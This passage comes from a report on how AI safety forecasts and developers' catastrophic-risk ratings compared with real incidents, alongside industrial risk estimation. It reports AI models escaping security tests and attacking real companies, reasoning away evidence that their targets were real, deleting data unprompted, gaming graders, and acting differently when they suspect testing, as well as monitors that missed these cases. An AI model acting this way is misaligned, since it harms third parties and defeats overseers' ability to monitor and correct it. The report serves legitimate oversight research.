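Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst miss would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they ran the model through different software from what serves real users, and they have since changed this. The two kinds of error can cancel each other out, so fixing only one could make some forecasts worse.

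Changes in how people use a model still affect how often it misbehaves. The rate of a given misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI sometimes changes a model's instructions after release, which may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on a long stretch of earlier conversations, and they now think using only the most recent ones might have been better.

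All four releases were also fairly similar products. If a new model could do something its predecessor couldn't, old conversations would contain few requests for it, so even a perfect simulation would not show how the new model responded to such requests.

The audit for new kinds of misbehavior also has a short record. The researchers expected it to find any new type that occurred more than about three times per 100,000 replies in the GPT-5.4 data, and it found none. Their expectation assumes that the audit never misses a behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if OpenAI had run it then.

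### Coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, servers and databases. Letting an unreleased model act on real ones could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the response to each action. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to some live services.

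The test used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what random guessing would give.

OpenAI explained in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safety document released with that model, that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much. That check would have been the next test of its published forecasts. Frequent improvements make it hard to build a track record, because each version of the method gets only one or two tests.

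The same document does contain one apparent success, a prediction that made OpenAI's new model look worse. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent inside OpenAI, would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use then found an increase of similar size. Some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol that staff were already using, so the prediction wasn't purely a forecast.

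In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehavior in 34 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, but Astra may have behaved better because it more often suspected it was being tested.

### Do models notice that they are in a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only in tests, developers will underestimate its risk. OpenAI has reported that evaluation awareness has affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

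According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, an early model mentioned that it might be in a test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. OpenAI's later o3 model did so significantly more often, and some of the training meant to make it better behaved at least doubled the rate.

Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation looked like a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test, and separately for any reasoning about how it was being graded or monitored.

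| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy identifies a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures. On the first measure, the separate copy identified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, slightly less than for real ones. The ordinary tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Some real users also test models informally or ask for help with schoolwork, which probably explains many of the real conversations mistaken for tests.

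A low rate of suspicion doesn't prove that a simulation is realistic. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models often become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that a simulation without such events may arouse less suspicion than real deployment. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures also often provoke misbehavior. A simulation with too few tool failures could therefore pass the awareness test and still underestimate how often the model will misbehave.

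The results for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra may show more evaluation awareness in every setting, and measuring its rate in real use would show whether it does. OpenAI prefers a different measure, how often the judge model can tell real sessions from simulated ones. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and a newer model might detect differences that it missed.

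OpenAI also removed every task in which either model had stated suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so stated suspicion can't explain its better result. Unstated suspicion might explain some of it, since OpenAI found that Astra had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning.

Suspicion was much more common in tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of runs at one high-effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, because the model was so often aware of being evaluated and testing lasted only three days. By this measure, the simulation is still a much better basis for forecasts than ordinary alignment tests, but its advantage is less clear than it was with GPT-5.2.

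### Forecasts from public conversations

OpenAI produced all of these results with its own models, graders and private conversations. Outsiders can't repeat the work with the same data, so Sheahan and Carroll tried a public substitute, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

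Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the models' real records. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. In the study of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

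The replays gave surprisingly good results for data two or three years old. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user had only said hello. Calculator hacking still appeared in the GPT-5.1 replays, at a rate similar to the actual one.

Six categories, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, have more to do with agents than with chat. WildChat's errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that Sheahan and Carroll give for all the misalignment categories together. The two figures presumably average the errors differently, and a few very inaccurate estimates may account for much of the 37. Either way, old chats are a poor basis for forecasting what an agent will do with tools that the chats' users didn't have.

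Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing those doubts in the chain of thought.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, a tool that Claude's developer, Anthropic, built to test for severe misbehavior. This might mean that ordinary chats provide some evidence about severe risks, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't claim to know which. The comparison doesn't show how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use. Only those companies have the records to check that, and Williams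 and colleagues have urged them to check.

### Behaviors too rare to simulate

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure that occurred once in ten million messages would happen about a hundred times daily.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to estimate such risks without waiting for a failure. Their method relies on the variation in a model's replies to the same request. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, and a test that records only one refusal per request can't measure it.

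A harmful answer that is unlikely on any single request can become likely over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

Much of the risk, however, often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a small test may not include any of them. Jones and colleagues therefore look at how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases. They first convert each probability $p$ to a score:

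$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Let $Q_\psi(n)$ be the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with record highs and lows, gives a few standard shapes for the top end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for which the top scores fall on a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$$

They estimate the line's parameters, $a$ and $b$, from the ten highest test scores, extend the line to a larger $n$, and convert the result back to a probability with $p = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$.

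Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the worst request in 100 makes the model misbehave about once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so about once in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst request in 10,000 should then succeed about once in 460 attempts, the worst in 100,000 about once in 60, and the worst in a million about once in 15, which would be a serious weakness in a model that looked almost perfectly safe in the test.

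#### How accurate were these forecasts?

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared the forecasts with results for up to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating thousands of replies.

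The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error that large might not matter in practice.

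A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The simpler method uses typical requests to predict extreme ones, while the Gumbel method uses only the extremes. But with just ten data points, a different sample of requests could give a noticeably different line.

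In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues generated many full replies to each request and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. Their forecasts for the worst request were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers also tested misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, by varying the instructions that tell a model what job it is doing and asking it multiple-choice questions. When no instructions in the test sample had produced a particular misaligned choice, the forecasts of how often instructions that did produce it would turn up were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average. The bell-curve method was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

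These results all come from held-out requests drawn from the same source as the requests used to make the forecasts. Jones and colleagues didn't compare any forecast with a real deployment or test what happens when users' requests differ from the test requests. Someone trying to get dangerous information will change their approach after a refusal, so real requests could be worse than the line predicts. The largest test was also at most a thousand times the size of the sample, so forecasting for billions of requests assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the range anyone has checked.

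## How have AI developers' catastrophic-risk ratings fared against incidents?

OpenAI could check its forecasts of everyday misbehavior by counting bad replies after release. Nobody can check a rating of catastrophic risk that way, because the rating is usually a phrase such as "very low" and no catastrophe has occurred. But developers support these ratings with claims about how their models behave and how well their safeguards work. Events in 2026 tested some of those claims, and several proved wrong.

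### What Anthropic's ratings cover

Anthropic published its first rating in October 2025, as practice for a possible future requirement under its own safety policy. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" sabotage risk, meaning the risk that it would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) relied mostly on evidence from before August 20, about ten weeks before publication. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both accepted the rating but doubted some of the arguments for it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant the rating to cover some future models too.

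Sabotage in this sense makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might spoil safety research, so that its developer later releases a more powerful model with a flaw the research should have found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, roughly describes the size of harm it covers as an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

That definition makes the rating very hard to test. If the chance of a catastrophe was 2%, sabotage of this size would raise it to 3%, leaving a 97% chance that none would occur. Even if one did occur, that would not show that sabotage had contributed.

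The February report rated four kinds of catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means threats to human existence or to the basic stability of the world.

| Harm | What it covers | February rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model misuses its access inside an organization and raises the risk of a later catastrophe | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research enough to upset the balance of power, or to let AI with dangerous goals do catastrophic harm | Very low |
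| Known chemical and biological weapons | AI helps individuals or small groups obtain them | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | AI helps better-resourced groups make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Within about seven months, Anthropic had raised its ratings for the first three from "very low" to "low". It raised the rating for known weapons retroactively, so it had come to judge its February rating too low.

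The rating for sabotage, which Anthropic now calls misalignment in high-stakes settings, has the longest history.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
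| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which gives the April rating, excludes honest mistakes by the model and deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk for Mythos Preview, but that the same standard of care would not be good enough for much more capable models.

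In June, the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (one model with two sets of safeguards) listed the risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, the company raised the rating to "low". Neither rating was defined by a number, so outsiders could not have used the incident record to tell which was right in June.

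Anthropic again rated the risk as very low when it released Opus 5 in July, because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying traits. Within days, news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

### Break-ins during security tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for information that would raise their scores on the test. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited.

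An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and that OpenAI did not by default monitor models under evaluation. The forecast in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol covered only coding work inside the company, so scoring it against a break-out from a hacking test would be unfair.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the review found. In each, the model's task was to break into a simulated target and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

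- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and gained access to its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers, and then got into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a third company's systems and stopped when it realized that they were real.

Neither of the two affected companies Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

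Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate was much higher when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, having deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organizations. That is 21% (95% interval about 10% to 36%), nearly 5,000 times the rate in the first search.

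The two rates aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's search covered several models and counted only break-ins, while the institute tested one model and counted a wider range of unwanted actions. Still, a gap that large suggests Anthropic's count was low mainly because most test runs gave the models little opportunity to do harm. Anthropic then built a simulated test that recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better on real systems.

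#### Anthropic changes its explanation

At first, Anthropic considered the three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Claude had been told that everything was simulated, and in its written reasoning it repeatedly described the real internet as part of the exercise.

Six weeks later, in a fuller assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same outputs without the earlier conversation, they were much more likely to recognize a real system.

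Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. It had described milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards. Its pre-release audits had not detected problems this severe, partly because it had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

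The change matters for the risk ratings because a tendency to explain away evidence of harm could appear in other settings, whereas a wrongly configured test is fairly easy to fix and provides little evidence about the model. Anthropic thinks the tendency is unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

### The incident that the first search missed

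When Anthropic published the February report, which centered on Opus 4.6, nobody at the company knew that an early version of the model had already broken into outside systems. The first search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff found these transcripts only in August, while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. Staff at the Salem nuclear plant likewise discovered the first shutdown failure only after the second prompted them to look.

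In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest incident then under discussion, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

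After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is fairly good evidence that the record is now more complete, but four known cases are a small test of the search. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The test also wasn't blind, because Anthropic already knew about those four incidents.

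The gap in the record weakens one argument behind the ratings. In April, Anthropic reasoned that it would have seen warning signs if its earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals. It gave this reasoning less weight for Mythos Preview than before, because that model was a bigger step up in capability, but still counted the argument in the model's favor. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and agreed with the "very low" rating, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

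Neither argument is strictly false. METR was writing about public use, while the January incident happened in a test of an unreleased version, and Anthropic found no sign that the model had a goal beyond its task. But Anthropic's argument that it would have noticed is weak, because it had not noticed a break-in recorded in its own transcripts.

Outsiders have an even less complete record. California and New York require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion in property. Booth reports that OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's August report also leaves out one incident. Anthropic had used Mythos 5 to review a draft against internal documents, and the review described the omitted incident as among the most informative about alignment. It suggested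 that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account of it.

### The missing biological-weapons filters

Anthropic's "very low" risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons relied on safeguards. Its February report lists filters that block dangerous answers as they are written, and manual vetting of anyone exempt from the filters. Neither safeguard worked as described for a large group of users.

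The filters had never covered the platforms on which contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers to help train it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had unfiltered access between May 2025 and April 2026 and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, often without screening that could have stopped the kind of person the filters were meant to stop. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of flagged messages, so no reviewer saw them.

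Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people try to make the model misbehave. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

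That conclusion is probably right, but the check has limits. If the 30 exercises came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, there was about a 5% chance that the sample would contain no concerning exercises even if about 35 of the 378 were concerning. Somebody with bad intentions would also have been hardest to spot in those exercises. No human would have read a conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

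Anthropic acknowledged that its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and it now rates the risk in February as "low". It also wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. In fault-tree terms, the company had reasonably estimated how often the filters would fail but omitted the possibility that they weren't running.

A second case involved some of the same vendors. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this access included Mythos Preview without its biological-weapons filters. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

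### METR's review of the automated research rating

In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) also concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support rating the risk from automated research as "very low".

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only whether AI could fully automate research. AI might speed up research a great deal before then, which could also be dangerous.

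METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the rating because of evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and prepared a second review to cover the planned changes. The second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), has the same main finding. Fixing a miscounted answer would not have made the survey much stronger.

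The objection about partial automation looks more important now than it did in May. By August, Anthropic was saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In November, Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cited a new METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for this risk in August, and Mowshowitz disagreed with the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. By then the risk rating had also gone up. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the risk from automated AI research as "low", because the model was still well below the level of the company's human researchers.

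Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review for the August report but did not. Anthropic did publish a review by the model Mythos 5, which took 24 minutes. The model pointed out its own conflict of interest, called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, and criticized one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair.

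### Why "very low" became "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. But Anthropic also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had chosen "low" to reflect greater uncertainty. According to the review by Mythos 5, senior people had argued both for and against the change.

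There is a good case that the incidents didn't refute the earlier ratings. No catastrophe occurred. In each of Anthropic's four incidents, a single copy of Claude was working on its assigned task and did not try to hide its actions or coordinate with other copies. The models also lacked the public versions' safeguards. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behavior.

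The absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence that a "very low" risk rating was accurate. Suppose "very low" meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year, but the true figure was 5%. The chance of no catastrophe in the 13 months after the pilot report would have been about 99.9% at the lower figure and 94.6% at the higher one. An uneventful 13 months therefore favors the lower figure by only about 1.06 to 1, even though the two differ by a factor of 50. Sabotage might also go unnoticed for years before it contributed to a catastrophe.

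Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its case into eight claims, including that models probably have little ability to act covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment would probably have shown up by now, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. Several of the eight depend on Anthropic being able to see what its models do, and the incidents exposed weaknesses in that ability. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. In the spring, Anthropic had also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in some runs, which it tries hard to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking.

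So it is hard to accept that only the uncertainty changed. One argument for "very low" was that Anthropic would have noticed warning signs, and the incidents weakened that argument. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a similar criticism but agrees with the overall rating of "low", and says he trusts the company somewhat more because it disclosed so much. He also objects that Anthropic's main categories leave out cyberattacks. Claude could therefore break into many more companies without directly contradicting any of the four ratings, much as Waymo's cars could pass stopped school buses without affecting their crash rate.

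The November rating of Mythos 5.2 is still "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with it. But test results may be getting harder to interpret. In 43% of Anthropic's audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, an AI judge found signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

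#### Has anyone published a number?

Anthropic gives its ratings only in words, and no other frontier developer appears to have published a probability of catastrophe from its own models that outsiders could score. The 50% figure in the February report is a threshold for how much harm a model would have to do, not the probability that it will do it. A probability of catastrophe would take a very long time to test, but a forecast of lesser incidents would not. If Anthropic had put a 1% chance in February on finding any break-in by its models within six months, it would have been clear by the end of July that the forecast had gone badly.

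## Why do estimates miss, and in which direction?

Most causes of estimation error described in this report make estimates too low. Two common causes make them too high, and these matter most for frequent failures and for systems that engineers keep repairing.

### What makes estimates too low

An unmodelled cause can only make an estimate too low, and the relative error is larger when the predicted event is rarer. Suppose an analyst overlooks a fault that occurs once in a million hours. The true failure rate would be only 0.1% higher than an estimate of one per thousand hours, but about a thousand times an estimate of one per billion hours. The Therac-25 fault tree underestimated the risk in this way because AECL left out programming errors.

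Rae and colleagues cite an engineer, Crawford, who looked at the few cases where safety estimates could be compared with accidents and found that nobody had quantified the issues that caused the accidents. They also cite Suokas and Pyy, who compared hazard analyses for several chemical plants with the plants' later accidents. The analysts had been best at foreseeing physical failures and worst at foreseeing management and design problems.

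Estimates for backup systems are also too low, sometimes far too low, when analysts wrongly assume that parts fail independently. The smallest estimate Rae and colleagues have seen is a one in 10<sup>72</sup> chance that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed. The analyst had assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, which gives this figure if each bolt has a one in a million chance of failing. If one bolt failure in a thousand had a cause that made all twelve fail, such as a bad batch of steel, the system's chance of failing would be about one in a billion.

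The shared cause can also be organizational or human. Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, points out that risk analysts for oil and gas plants multiply the failure probabilities of gas detection, emergency shutdown and fire-fighting equipment. Yet the same budget cut or incompetent technician can weaken all of them.

Unrepresentative tests and data can cause errors in either direction, but systems usually face harsher conditions in service than in tests. The Boeing 787's battery estimate relied on industrial cells that had never flown. Miller describes a similar problem with leaks. Most recorded leaks are small and come from worn seals and badly tightened joints, while major accidents tend to come from brittle fractures, overpressure or mistakes in reconnecting equipment. Analysts fit a curve to all the leaks and extend it to the large ones, which Miller compares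 to predicting cancer rates from data on the common cold. The resulting estimate could be too high or too low.

A standard figure for pressure vessels shows the bias more clearly. Cooke (2017) quotes a default rate of one sudden, complete release per two million years, which excludes failures caused by corrosion, fatigue from vibration, operating errors and external impacts. The source of the figure states these exclusions, but Cooke says people usually forget them.

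Designers often assume that people will respond quickly and correctly, which tends to make risk estimates too low. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would do so within about four seconds. But people also rescue failing systems, as the operators at Salem did when they shut the reactor down by hand, and an estimate that ignores this will be too high. A safeguard may also change how people behave. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is higher than before.

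A risk estimate is too low if it assumes a safeguard that isn't working. Anthropic's missing biological-weapons filters are one example. Rae and colleagues describe a risk assessment that rated a hazard acceptable because of a planned safeguard. Another section of the assessment stated that engineers had abandoned the safeguard because of technical problems, and it proposed no replacement.

Changes in operating conditions can make an estimate too high or too low. Rising seat belt use made the forecast of lives saved by airbags too high, but it also made cars safer. Sometimes only people's knowledge of the conditions changes. Fukushima's designers planned for a tsunami of 5.7 meters. Later modeling suggested that a 15.7-meter tsunami was credible, and the one that caused the accident was about 14 meters high.

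Pressure to meet a risk target pushes estimates down, because the target is a maximum. Boeing's predicted rate of battery venting was about the same as the permitted rate. Rae and colleagues note that the committee that reviewed the 1975 Reactor Safety Study complained of "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters". An analyst can lower an estimate this way without being dishonest, by questioning inputs that give a failing result more closely than those that give a passing one.

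### What makes estimates too high

Analysts who are unsure of a value often choose a pessimistic one. The effects multiply, so doubling each of five inputs to be safe raises the result by a factor of 32. This caution may explain why many plants' estimates for the shutdown systems of boiling-water reactors were well above the figure calculated later.

Cautious inputs don't guarantee a cautious overall estimate, though, because they don't account for causes the analyst left out. Rae and colleagues also cite fire safety research that found assumptions meant to be conservative often weren't.

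Repairs also make estimates look too high, because the later record covers a system that has been improved since the estimate. This may be why Waymo's cars had far fewer serious crashes than its 2020 figures implied. Miller gives the example of parts that corrode through after ten years, plus or minus one. In a plant with 100 of these parts, the first should fail after about nine years. A model that gives each part a constant failure rate of one per ten years would predict the first failure after about five weeks, and about 90 failures in the first nine years. When the first part fails, the operators will probably inspect and replace the others, so most of the predicted failures never happen.

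But if nobody inspects the parts, nearly all of them will fail within about two years, and the same constant rate will be far too low for that period. An estimate can therefore look too high or too low depending on when someone checks it. New rockets show the opposite pattern, because most of their excess failures happen in the first few launches.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

In earlier comparisons, teams' estimates differed by up to six orders of magnitude, but a later European exercise gives a better idea of where such differences come from. From 1998 to 2001, seven teams from consultancies, research institutes, a university and Britain's safety regulator separately assessed the risks of one ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results for eleven possible accidents.

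Six teams calculated accident frequencies. The coordinators found that the results differed partly because the teams had assumed different basic facts. For one ten-inch pipe, the teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 meters, and one team thought the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. The coordinators then gave all the teams the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

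| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | After fixing basic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

For the ten-inch pipe, almost the whole difference came from facts that any analyst could have checked with the plant's staff. Teams in a real assessment would therefore disagree less than they did in the first round. This weakens, but doesn't overturn, the case that Rae and colleagues make from such exercises. By Lauridsen and colleagues' own figures, the estimates for the ship's loading arm still differed by a factor of about 600, and those for the truck's tank had moved further apart. They therefore understate the remaining differences when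 they describe them as basically one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's loading arm.

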